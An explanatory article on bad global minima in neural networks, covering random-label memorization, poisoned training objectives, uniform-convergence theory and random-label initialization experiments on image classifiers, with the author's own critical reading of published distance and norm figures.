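# Bad global minima: neural networks that fit their training data and generalize poorly

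## What is a bad global minimum?

A bad global minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the network gets every training example right but still does poorly on new examples of the same kind. The term comes from *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), a study of image classifiers by Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas. Modern networks are large enough to have many such settings, but ordinary training rarely seems to end in one. The subject is part of the study of generalization, which tries to explain why a network that fits its training data would also do well on new data.

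### Training, testing and loss

A classification problem starts from a training set, a list of examples each labelled with a class. CIFAR-10, a dataset used throughout this literature, contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels on a side and labelled with one of ten classes, such as cat, ship or truck. Training uses 50,000 of the photographs, and the other 10,000 are held out from training as the test set.

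A classifier is a rule that assigns a class to every possible input, and its training error is the fraction of the training set that it labels wrongly. In use, its true risk matters instead. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define this as the probability that the classifier mislabels an example drawn at random from the distribution that produced the training set. Nobody knows that distribution, so researchers estimate the risk from the test accuracy, the fraction of the test set that the classifier labels correctly. Because the test set comes from the same source as the training set, a network at a bad global minimum fails on ordinary examples, even when conditions haven't changed and no adversary has chosen the inputs.

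A neural network is a classifier with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Each setting of the weights defines one classifier, and training searches among these settings.

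Training error is a poor guide for that search, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every answer as it was. Training therefore works on a smoother quantity, the loss. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, write in the form

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(x_i, y_i),$$

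where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $n$ for the number of training examples, and $p_\theta(x_i, y_i)$ for the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y_i$ of example $x_i$. Gradient descent lowers this loss step by step. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

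with the learning rate $\eta$ controlling the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. In the CIFAR experiments of Liu and colleagues a batch held 128 images and training went through the whole set 350 times, which comes to about 137,000 steps.

### Networks that can fit any labels

A network is overparameterized if it has enough parameters to fit its training set under any labeling. This takes a modest number of parameters. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any $n$ target values on $n$ distinct examples of $d$ input numbers each. Their construction projects the examples onto a line, along a direction that keeps them all apart. Each example gets a unit with a threshold just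 below that example's position, so the unit outputs zero for every example at a lower position. Starting from the lowest example, one can then set the output weights in order, choosing each to correct the error that remains at its example. For CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this requires 102,352 weights. The small version of the Inception image network in their experiments has 1,649,402.

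An interpolating network classifies every training example correctly, so its training error is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026) use the same criterion for classification in *Deep lifts*. Some papers, such as Belkin's *Fit without fear* (2021), use a stricter definition that requires the network's output values to match their targets exactly. Belkin notes that practitioners rarely train to that point. They usually stop when the loss on held-out data no longer falls.

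Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would. They replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and ran SGD with unchanged settings. Without regularizers, the small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. This made the good result on true labels puzzling. Classical learning theory guarantees generalization when the classifiers that training can reach are too limited to fit arbitrary labels, since a close fit is then evidence of a real pattern. Because the same procedure had fitted patternless labels to the same images, SGD could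 not be assumed to reach only a small, well-behaved part of what a large network can express, and a perfect fit could no longer count as evidence of a pattern.

The finding held up when *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the experiment on both datasets. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds something roughly similar in language models, where every model with enough capacity memorizes small datasets completely. It estimates the storage capacity of transformers at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. There is less agreement about what the finding implies. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes it to show only that explanations based on architecture alone are too weak. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) goes further and argues that the behavior is not peculiar to deep networks,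 because simple linear models can also fit noisy labels perfectly and generalize reasonably well. On that account, existing theory can explain the behavior as long as the model has a prior preference for some solutions over others. This is a fair reply to claims that the behavior is miraculous, but it doesn't establish which preference a real training run has or where it comes from. Sterkenburg and colleagues still consider the explanation incomplete.

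### What selects one fit over another

Explicit regularization is whatever a designer adds to training in order to favour some solutions. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks them a little at every step. Data augmentation trains on altered copies of each example, such as shifted or flipped images, under the original label. In their update of the random-label paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, describe regularization as a way of breaking ties among the many solutions that agree with the data. It cannot be the only one. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set with both additions and 85.75% with neither. (Plain SGD, a term that recurs below, means SGD with neither of them and without momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps over into the next.)

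The rest of the selection is implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to arrive at some interpolating networks rather than others even though no term in the loss favors them. For example, when a linear model has more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors can fit the labels exactly. Each SGD step adds a multiple of one example to the weight vector, so a run that starts from zero can only produce weighted sums of the examples. If the examples are linearly independent, exactly one such sum fits all the labels, and it is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent turns the weight vector toward the separator with the widest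 margin.

Even so, a small norm is an unreliable sign that a solution generalizes well. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST handwritten digits with a linear method of this kind, adding a preprocessing step raised the solution's norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

### Two networks with perfect training accuracy

Huang and colleagues give an example of a good global minimum and a bad one. They trained two ResNet-18s, a standard image architecture, to classify digits from Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of photographed house numbers. Both networks have a training accuracy of 100%, but on the test set one gets 97.1% of the digits right and the other 28.2%, which is about 25 times as many mistakes. The two runs had the same starting weights and settings, except that the less accurate network was also trained to get a set of extra digits wrong.

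A bad global minimum is an interpolating network whose test accuracy is far below what ordinary training reaches on the same data with the same architecture. "Far below" has no agreed threshold, but the gap of 69 percentage points in the SVHN pair clearly qualifies. The architecture has to be the same because some architectures generalize poorly even with ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained a network of three fully connected hidden layers that fits CIFAR-10 perfectly and scores only 52.39% on the test set, but ordinary training of that architecture does little better. A network that has memorized random labels doesn't qualify either, because it gets about nine tenths of its training set wrong when measured against the true labels.

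### Why "global minimum" is a loose name

A global minimum of the loss is a setting of the weights at which the loss takes its lowest possible value. An interpolating network has no such setting under cross-entropy. The network uses exponentials to turn its scores into probabilities, so every wrong class has a probability above zero, the correct class has a probability below one, and the loss stays positive, though it can get arbitrarily close to zero. With two classes, an example whose correct score leads by $m$ contributes $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ to the loss, which is 0.313 for a lead of 1, 0.127 for a lead of 2, and about 0.00005 for a lead of 10. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every lead and lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

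Soudry and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the loss has a greatest lower bound of zero that no finite weights attain. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets* (2024) gives a corresponding lemma for residual networks, which include ResNet-18.

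Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues objected to the name on other grounds in a 2021 replication report, also titled *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They preferred "local minimum" because 100% training accuracy does not show that the loss is at its global lowest. The scaling argument is a reason to reject that name too. If doubling the last layer lowers the loss, so does enlarging it by a tenth of a percent, which means the point is not the lowest even in its own neighbourhood. "Interpolating network" is exact because it refers only to the answers on the training set. Liu and colleagues themselves write of "(near-)global minima" at one point, and "bad global minimum" is best read as an established label for a bad interpolating network.

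The term "global minimum" is literally correct in some settings. The squared loss, which measures the squared difference between output and target, reaches zero at an exact fit, and theoretical work such as *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) uses "global" for minima of zero loss. Weight decay also produces true minima at finite weights, since the penalty eventually outweighs any gain from scaling up the weights. Two networks that fit the training data exactly may then differ in the penalized loss that training minimizes, so the one that generalizes poorly need not be a global minimum of that loss.

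### Existence, reach, persistence and likelihood

Discussions of bad global minima often conflate several questions that need different evidence. The easiest is whether such minima exist. Applying the construction of Zhang and colleagues to all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with correct labels on the training images and wrong labels on the test images, gives a two-layer network with 122,352 weights that has perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy. Liu and colleagues call the existence of bad minima "rather unsurprising", and *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves it for a formally defined class of "bad interpolators".

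Whether gradient descent can reach a bad minimum is a harder question only if the starting weights are restricted, since a run could otherwise start at one. Liu and colleagues allow the starting weights to depend on the training images but not on their true labels. They meet this condition by first training the network on random labels.

A training run that reaches a bad minimum may not stay there. The loss still has a nonzero gradient when a network fits its training data perfectly, so SGD keeps moving the weights, and weight decay keeps shrinking them regardless of the fit. Depending on the training procedure, these updates can lead to a better solution or leave the network about as bad as before.

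A network deliberately built to generalize poorly is not evidence of how likely ordinary training, with random starting weights and the usual settings, is to reach a bad minimum. Liu and colleagues observe that runs from independent random starts tend to generalize about equally well, which suggests that SGD avoids bad minima in practice. This could be because bad minima are scarce or because something in the procedure leads away from them, and researchers disagree about whether they are scarce. Soudry and colleagues wrote that most global minima will not generalize well. Madhow and Wang prove nearly the reverse for networks with bounded weights. They show that an interpolating network drawn uniformly at random generalizes, provided that a much smaller network could account for the data and that the training set is large enough. The more closely real networks and datasets meet those conditions,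 the less SGD itself is needed to explain why training avoids bad minima.

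## How is a network made to fit the training set and fail the test?

Researchers usually make a bad global minimum by adding wrongly labeled examples, called a poison set, to the training data. These examples come from the same source as the training set. The network learns to label the training set correctly and the poison set incorrectly. If it also mislabels images in neither set, the result is a bad global minimum.

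### The capacity argument

Suppose a training set $S$ has $n$ examples with true labels, and a poison set $P$ has $m$ examples with wrong labels. If a network has enough parameters to fit any labeling of these $n + m$ examples, then at least one setting of its weights classifies all of $S$ correctly and all of $P$ incorrectly. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues make it plausible that ordinary image networks can fit any labeling.

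*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes an experiment that adds a "confusion set" of randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images to a training set of 10,000 correctly labeled ones. With ten classes, about a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance. The network trained on both sets generally reaches zero error on both, so it fits the original 10,000 images perfectly. Changing the size of the confusion set gives minima that generalize to different degrees.

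This argument is incomplete, however, because a network that is wrong on $m$ chosen examples need not be wrong on new ones. It could be right everywhere except in a tiny region around each poison example, and so fit the mixture perfectly and still do well on the test set. We need experiments to find out whether a real network's errors spread beyond those regions.

### Training towards specific wrong labels

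Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, published in the same month as the confusion-set experiment, call the extra examples an attack set and give them their own term in the loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\;\gamma\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in P}\ell(f_\theta(x),\tilde y).$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\tilde y$ is the wrong label assigned to a poison image. The first term is small when the network classifies the training set correctly, and the second is small when it gives each poison image its wrong label. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it increases the penalty for correct answers on the poison set.

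In their simplest example, they fitted fully connected networks, without any regularizer, to five noisy points from a cubic polynomial. Even a network with 12 layers and about 18,000 parameters stayed close to the cubic. When they added attack points, a network fitted the same five points with a far more complicated curve.

In their image experiments, Wu and colleagues trained a network with 3,781 parameters, using the first 512 training images of MNIST or SVHN as the training set and drawing the attack set from the rest. In a larger experiment, they trained a ResNet-32 with about half a million parameters, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as the training set and the other 40,000 as the attack set. Each term is an average over its own set, so the relative weight of a training image and an attack image also depends on the sizes of the sets. At $\gamma = 1$, one CIFAR-10 training image carries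 as much weight as four attack images. If the attack set contained all of the remaining 59,488 MNIST images, one training image would carry as much weight as about 116 attack images.

If a network can fit both sets, both terms can approach zero at any positive $\gamma$. The value of $\gamma$ then affects which joint solution training finds, but not whether one exists. The small network probably couldn't fit a very large attack set with random wrong labels. If it stores 3.6 bits per parameter, the upper estimate for transformers in *How much do language models memorize?*, it has room for the wrong labels of only about 4,300 images. But a bad minimum requires a perfect fit only on the 512 training images, so the attack term can stay well above zero. In that case, a high $\gamma$ could also keep the network from fitting the training set.

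Wu and colleagues varied $\gamma$ and the size of the attack set to produce dozens of networks with about 100% training accuracy. The networks differed widely in test accuracy, and some did no better than random guessing, so the errors had spread to new images.

### Training away from the correct label

Huang and colleagues do not specify which wrong answer the network should give. Their loss is

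$$\frac{1-\beta}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}-\log p_\theta(x,y)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in P}-\log\bigl[1-p_\theta(x,y)\bigr],$$

where $y$ is the correct label in both sums. The left-hand term is ordinary cross-entropy. The other, the reverse cross-entropy, falls as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and it doesn't matter which other class gains. A poison image whose correct label has probability 0.99 contributes 4.61. At a probability of 0.5 the contribution is 0.69, and at 0.1, the level of blind guessing among ten classes, it is only 0.11. Most of the pressure is therefore on confident correct answers. With specific wrong labels, a guessing network would still have a cross-entropy of about 2.3 per attack image, and training would keep pushing it towards confident errors.

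The poison factor $\beta$ is also the fraction of each batch that comes from the poison set. In a batch of 128 images, a factor of 0.25 means 32 poison images and 96 training images. Raising $\beta$ strengthens the poison term and weakens the training term.

With two classes, reverse cross-entropy equals ordinary cross-entropy with the labels flipped, because the two class probabilities sum to 1. The two constructions are then the same up to an overall scale, with $\gamma = \beta/(1-\beta)$. A poison factor of $\beta = 0.5$ corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, and $\beta = 0.9$ corresponds to $\gamma = 9$.

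SVHN suits this method because it comes with about 531,000 extra labeled images from the same distribution, which Huang and colleagues used for poisoning. Their poisoned ResNet-18 therefore got its 28.2% test accuracy without training on the test images. They also poisoned networks on two-dimensional data, where they could plot the learned class regions. Many training points sat on small "islands" of the correct class surrounded by the other class, or at the tips of narrow "peninsulas". Networks trained with different poison factors all had training accuracies above 99.5%, but as their test accuracy fell, each class spread further into the other's region.

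Since training and poison images come from the same distribution, no general feature separates them, and the network has to memorize which images are which. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, saw signs of this when they applied the method to a 3.4-million-parameter ConvNeXt, a newer image architecture, on CIFAR-10. Early in training, poisoning worsened the losses on the training, validation and poison images. Around step 30,000, the validation and poison losses diverged sharply. Plausibly, the two loss terms at first pull the same general features in opposite directions, until the network learns to recognize individual poison images. The final network had a low training loss but generalized worse than an unpoisoned one.

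In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) added wrongly labeled images to subsets of 6,000 MNIST and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Even an addition of about 3% noticeably reduced the volume of the low-loss region around the minimum, although a few CIFAR-10 runs with few added images were exceptions.

### Bad minima close to an ordinary training run

Huang and colleagues tested whether the bad minima lie far from where ordinary training goes. They used the swiss roll, a problem in which a network must separate two classes of points arranged in spirals on a plane. They trained a network with standard SGD and saved its weights after every tenth epoch (pass through the training set). From each saved point, they started a new run with the poisoned loss.

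In these runs, changing the loss was enough to divert the network from every saved point to a bad minimum nearby. All of these minima had nearly perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where chance is 50%. The original run reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy.

"Nearby" is a loose term here. Huang and colleagues plotted the weights with t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data into a plane. It tends to keep neighbors together but distorts distances, so the plot cannot show how far away the bad minima are relative to the length of the run. The search also covers only one run on a simple problem.

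A more basic limit of both constructions is that they use labeled data that ordinary training doesn't have. In a two-class problem, flipping the poison set's labels back would even give a larger, correct training set. The experiments therefore prove that bad minima exist, and the swiss-roll search suggests that some are close to the path of SGD, but neither result implies that training on the original set would end in one. The random-label starts of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, need no extra labels.

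### Guarantees that cover every interpolating network

Existence alone is enough to rule out one kind of explanation for good generalization. Write $R(h)$ for the true risk of a classifier $h$ and $\hat R_S(h)$ for its training error. Classical guarantees take the following form: with high probability over the draw of the training set,

$$R(h)\le \hat R_S(h)+B\qquad\text{for every } h \text{ in a class } \mathcal H.$$

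Wu and colleagues point out that such a bound must hold even for the worst classifier in the class. The poisoned SVHN network has zero training error and 71.8% test error, so $B$ must be at least about 0.72 for any class that contains it. If the class contains a network that guesses among ten equally common classes on the test set, $B$ must be at least 0.9. A bound of 0.9 is vacuous, since guessing achieves the same error without training. Restricting the class to interpolating networks doesn't help, because the poisoned networks also interpolate.

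This conclusion relies on the measured test errors as well as on capacity, because a class may be able to fit any labels even when all its members have a low true risk. This can happen if every classifier in the class is right except in tiny regions around finitely many points. A useful guarantee has to exclude the poisoned networks, for example by covering only the networks that the training procedure produces.

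### Uniform convergence without bad networks

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, prove that even this restriction can fail. Uniform convergence means bounding the gap between true risk and training error for all classifiers in a class at once. They make the class as small as possible. Choose a collection $\mathcal S_\delta$ of training sets with a total probability of at least $1-\delta$, run the training algorithm on each, and let $\mathcal H_\delta$ contain only the resulting classifiers. The tightest uniform bound is then the smallest value that the expression

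$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal S_\delta}\;\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_\delta}\bigl|R(h)-\hat R_S(h)\bigr|$$

can take over all choices of $\mathcal S_\delta$. It compares each classifier with every training set in the collection, including those that other classifiers learned from.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has a short part that determines the label and a long part of $D$ coordinates of Gaussian noise. One pass of gradient descent from zero aligns the weights with the direction in the short part that predicts the label, but also adds the noise of every training example, multiplied by its label. On a training example, the short part contributes 4 to the score in favor of the correct label, and the noise contributes about 32, mainly because the example's noise overlaps with its own copy in the weights. On a new example, the short part still contributes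 4 and, if $D$ is large enough, the noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is right.

If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example and the labels are kept, the score becomes about $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. For $\delta \le 1/4$, every choice of $\mathcal S_\delta$ therefore contains both members of at least one such pair. By the theorem, the actual gap between true risk and training error is at most a small $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, while the tightest uniform bound is at least $1-\epsilon$.

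This differs from the point about bad minima, because the bound is nearly vacuous even if every classifier in the class has a true risk below $\epsilon$. The large gap here is between a good classifier's true risk and its error on a training set it was not trained on, whereas a poisoned network has a large gap on its own training set.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect empirically in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The task was to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. After training, they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every altered point, although its error on ordinary test points was low and fell as the training set grew. They note that their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularization.

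Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learned classifier may not belong to any class with a good uniform bound. They replace it with a surrogate that does belong to such a class, and bound the difference between the two by other means. For linear regression, the surrogate is the solution the same method would reach if the training labels had no noise. Uniform convergence is therefore a useful part of the explanation, but it must be combined with the bound on that difference.

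Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) raise a more direct objection in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. A guarantee only has to prevent true risk from being much higher than training error, but the theorem's counterexample has a low true risk and a high training error. Nagarajan and Kolter say their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. Both papers agree that existing proofs essentially produce two-sided bounds. The theorem is therefore better evidence against the usual methods of proof than against the possibility of a useful guarantee.

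Zhou and colleagues also show that a guarantee for interpolating predictors can work if it also requires a low norm. In a noisy linear regression problem with many irrelevant features, they consider every predictor that fits the data exactly and has a norm at most $\alpha$ times the smallest possible. In the limit of large samples, the worst of these has $\alpha^2$ times the risk of the best possible predictor, so a norm 10% above the minimum raises the risk by at most 21%. Neither an exact fit nor a low norm is enough by itself. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives a bound for finite samples that depends on the Gaussian width of the class of predictors, a measure of its size. A comparable guarantee for image networks would need a condition that the ordinary SVHN network meets and the poisoned one does not.

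## What happens when training starts from memorized random labels?

A network that has memorized random labels for its training images can then learn the true labels perfectly and still do much worse on the test set than a network trained from ordinary random weights. Liu and colleagues found this with plain SGD. They found that the gap disappears if the training on true labels includes weight decay, data augmentation and momentum.

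### Building the random-label start

The first stage has two settings, a replication factor $R$ and a noise level $N$. Liu and colleagues make $R$ copies of each training image, set a random $N$% of the pixels in each copy to zero, and give each copy a label drawn uniformly at random. They then train a randomly initialized network on the copies with plain SGD until it fits every label, or until it converges if the architecture can't reach 100% training accuracy. The resulting weights are the random-label start. From there, the second stage trains the whole network on the original images with their true labels.

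Because every copy gets its own label, two copies of the same photograph have different labels nine times out of ten on a dataset with ten classes. The network can fit these labels only because the copies have different pixels zeroed. At $N = 10$, about 102 of a CIFAR image's 1,024 pixels are zeroed, and the network has to base its answer partly on which ones. This is an odder task than memorizing one random label per photograph, since it rewards the network for reacting to details unrelated to the object in the picture.

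Coelho and colleagues noticed that the released code zeroes one random color channel of each chosen pixel, which produces red, green and blue patches instead of black ones. They kept this behavior in their replication, so both sets of results are for colored noise. A conference reviewer of the original paper asked whether the zeroing was needed. Some alteration is necessary when $R$ is above 1, but an earlier experiment, described below, produced milder damage with unaltered images.

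Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy problem, in which a small ReLU network separates two clusters of 50 points each in the plane. SGD from a random start produces a boundary almost midway between the clusters. A network that has fitted random labels has an extremely convoluted boundary, which passes very close to many points. When SGD continues from there with the true labels, the network classifies every point correctly but keeps much of the convoluted boundary. Adding weight decay and augmentation to this training makes the boundary simple again.

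### Test accuracy after training on the true labels

The main experiments used four architectures (VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-40) and four datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 (90,000 training and 90,000 test images) and Restricted ImageNet (about 123,000 training images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels). Each of the 16 combinations had five runs with different random seeds. On the CIFAR datasets, the learning rate was 0.1 for 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. The experiments kept to standard schedules like this one because a very large learning rate might by itself move SGD away from a bad initialization.

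"Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them" compared plain SGD with SGD plus random crops and flips, weight decay and momentum of 0.9. With plain SGD, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached a test accuracy of 84.8% from random initial weights and 56.0% from weights that had memorized random labels. Training accuracy was 100% in both cases, and the results varied by less than a percentage point between seeds. With the additions, the network reached 95.3% test accuracy from either start.

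The 29-point gap makes the 56.0% network a bad global minimum, though poisoning can produce more extreme ones. The study's largest drop was about 40 points, on CIFAR-100. DenseNet-40 had a comparatively small drop, but it is a less clean test because it fell slightly short of 100% training accuracy on some datasets.

Raising $R$ made the damage worse. On CIFAR-10, with the noise level fixed at 10%, the test accuracy of plain SGD fell quickly over the first few copies and then more slowly, while that of the full recipe was unaffected. Liu and colleagues did not raise $R$ further because the time needed to create the initialization grows in proportion to $R$.

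They had expected memorization to harm the network by using up some of its capacity, but this explanation is doubtful. A random label among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so one copy of the CIFAR-10 training set carries about 166,000 bits. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights. If it could store 3.6 bits per weight, the estimate for transformers cited earlier, each copy would take up less than half a percent of its capacity. The network also had enough capacity left to fit all 50,000 true labels. A better explanation has to account for why the network keeps using features it learned for the random labels when it no longer needs them.

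Liu and colleagues report that networks reached 100% training accuracy about equally fast from both starting points, so someone watching only the training curve would not have noticed the problem.

### How far the weights move

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each run travelled. They defined the distance between a starting point $W_1$ and a final network $W_2$ as

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 - W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F},$$

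where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD moved 0.21 from the random-label start, and the full recipe moved 12.4. The other three architectures gave between 0.19 and 0.35 for plain SGD on this dataset, and between 26.8 and 36.3 for the full recipe. Liu and colleagues conclude that plain SGD makes only the small repairs needed to fit the true labels, while the full recipe drives the network far away from the bad start.

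The figure for plain SGD supports this reading, but the figure for the full recipe exaggerates the contrast. The formula divides by the norm of the final weights, and weight decay makes those weights smaller. By the triangle inequality,

$$d - 1 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert W_1\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F} \;\le\; d + 1,$$

so a distance of 12.4 is possible only if the final weights have between 1/13.4 and 1/11.4 of the norm they started with. If one divides by the norm of the starting weights instead, the full recipe moved between 0.93 and 1.09, which is about the distance from the start to the origin. On the same scale plain SGD moved between 0.17 and 0.26. The full recipe therefore went somewhere between 3.5 and 6.3 times as far, and not 60 times as far as the published figures suggest.

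In principle, a run that only shrank every weight by a factor of 13.4 would also give a distance of 12.4. Most layers of a ResNet are followed by batch normalization, which rescales their outputs to a standard size, so shrinking the weights of those layers would hardly change the network's predictions. The recovery in test accuracy is the evidence that the full recipe leaves the bad solution, and the distance adds little to it.

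A similar problem affects another of the paper's conclusions, that bad networks lie close to almost any random starting point. For ResNet-18, the relative distance from the initial random weights was 0.87 for the random-label weights and 0.95 for the good solution that plain SGD found. But the published distances imply that memorization at least doubled the norm of the weights. When the final weights have a much larger norm than the initial ones, the initial weights contribute little to the difference, and the ratio is near 1 wherever the run ends. The figures do show that, by this measure, training moved the weights no farther to reach a bad network than to reach a good one.

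### Larger weights and fragile predictions

Further measurements on ResNet-50 suggest that the bad networks are more complicated functions. These measurements were the Frobenius norm and two path norms, which combine the weights along every route from input to output. On CIFAR-10, plain SGD ended with larger norms from the random-label start than from a random start, and the full recipe ended with smaller norms from both starts.

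The other measurement used adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The fast gradient sign method computes how the loss depends on each pixel and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. On all four datasets, these changes more easily caused errors in the networks that plain SGD reached from a random-label start. This would be expected if their decision boundaries pass close to many images, as in the toy problem.

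### The earlier experiment and the replications

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) used the same two-stage design in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, a year before the first version of the paper by Liu and colleagues. They credit the idea to Xavier Boix. They trained a five-layer convolutional network for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 images with some of the labels randomly swapped, and then for 80 epochs on the true labels. To compare the runs fairly, they picked the saved network from each run whose training loss was closest to 0.006. All the selected networks had zero training error, but test error was higher when more labels had been swapped in the first stage. In the plots in the first version of their paper, *Classical generalization bounds are surprisingly tight for Deep Networks*, test error rises from a little over 30% with no swapped labels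 to about 40% with all of them swapped. The same trend appeared on CIFAR-100.

This drop is much smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found, as they note when they cite the memo. The earlier experiment used a small network with about 189,000 weights, a fixed 30 epochs of memorization and one unaltered copy of each image, and any of these could account for the difference. The experiment is useful because the harm increased gradually as more labels were swapped, which makes the damage unlikely to be specific to one extreme procedure. Liu and colleagues' main addition was to test whether regularization repairs the damage, which Liao and colleagues did not do.

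Coelho and colleagues replicated part of the later study in 2021. They rewrote the experiment from scratch in JAX instead of the original PyTorch, because software libraries differ in how they initialize weights and the claim is about initialization. They had limited computing power, so they tested only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with plain SGD and with the full recipe, but they kept the five seeds. Their training and test accuracies were close to the original ones.

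Coelho and colleagues only partly reproduced the results on weight norms. They could not reproduce the pattern in the path norms, and suggest that implementation details or the nonlinear scale of the original plots could be responsible. They saw a similar trend in the Frobenius norm, but their values were around $10^5$, while the original plot for ResNet-18 has values around $10^{50}$. With 11 million weights, a norm that large would require a typical weight above $10^{46}$, which is beyond the range of the single-precision numbers normally used in training. The original plot probably shows some other quantity, perhaps a product of norms over the layers. The claim that bad networks have larger weights therefore has weaker support than the claim about their accuracy.

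Other groups have since used random-label starts to produce networks that generalize poorly. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) applies the method to a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units and 20,000 MNIST digits. Averaged over 15 runs, the final test error rose with the number of epochs spent on random labels, as did a measure of the network's sensitivity to its inputs. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) reports larger gaps between training and test performance after a random-label start, for a fully connected network on MNIST and for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), plain SGD also does worse from a random-label start when the network trains on adversarially perturbed images. These studies cover only image classifiers and small datasets, but together they make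 it unlikely that a coding error or an unlucky choice of architecture explains the effect.

### When random-label pretraining seems to help

Pretraining on random labels often helps, according to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the same conference and in the same year as Liu and colleagues' paper. In *Learning from Setbacks*, Ravichandran, Dandi and colleagues (2023) note the contrast between the two results and ask when starting from weights trained on random labels leads to poor generalization. They propose using minimal models to find out, with the quality of the learned features and the structure of the data as possible causes.

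Much of the conflict comes from the word "help", which Maennel and colleagues use to mean that the network fits its second training set faster. In their opening example, VGG16 networks memorize random labels for 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and then learn the true labels of 25,000 others. The pretrained network learns faster than one trained from scratch with one group of settings, and more slowly with another. In both cases its final test accuracy on the true labels is lower than that of the network trained from scratch, which is a mild form of the harm that Liu and colleagues describe. Maennel and colleagues mention the lower accuracy but do not investigate it.

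The two designs differ in several other ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Maennel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the second stage | The same images | Different images from the same dataset |
| Random labels on CIFAR-10 | All 50,000 images, in $R$ altered copies | 5,000 to 25,000 images, unaltered |
| Length of the first stage | Until training accuracy is 100% | 20 to 200 epochs |
| Last layer | Kept | Replaced with new random weights |
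| Size of the other weights | Kept | Reset to the initial norm, except in ResNet-18 |
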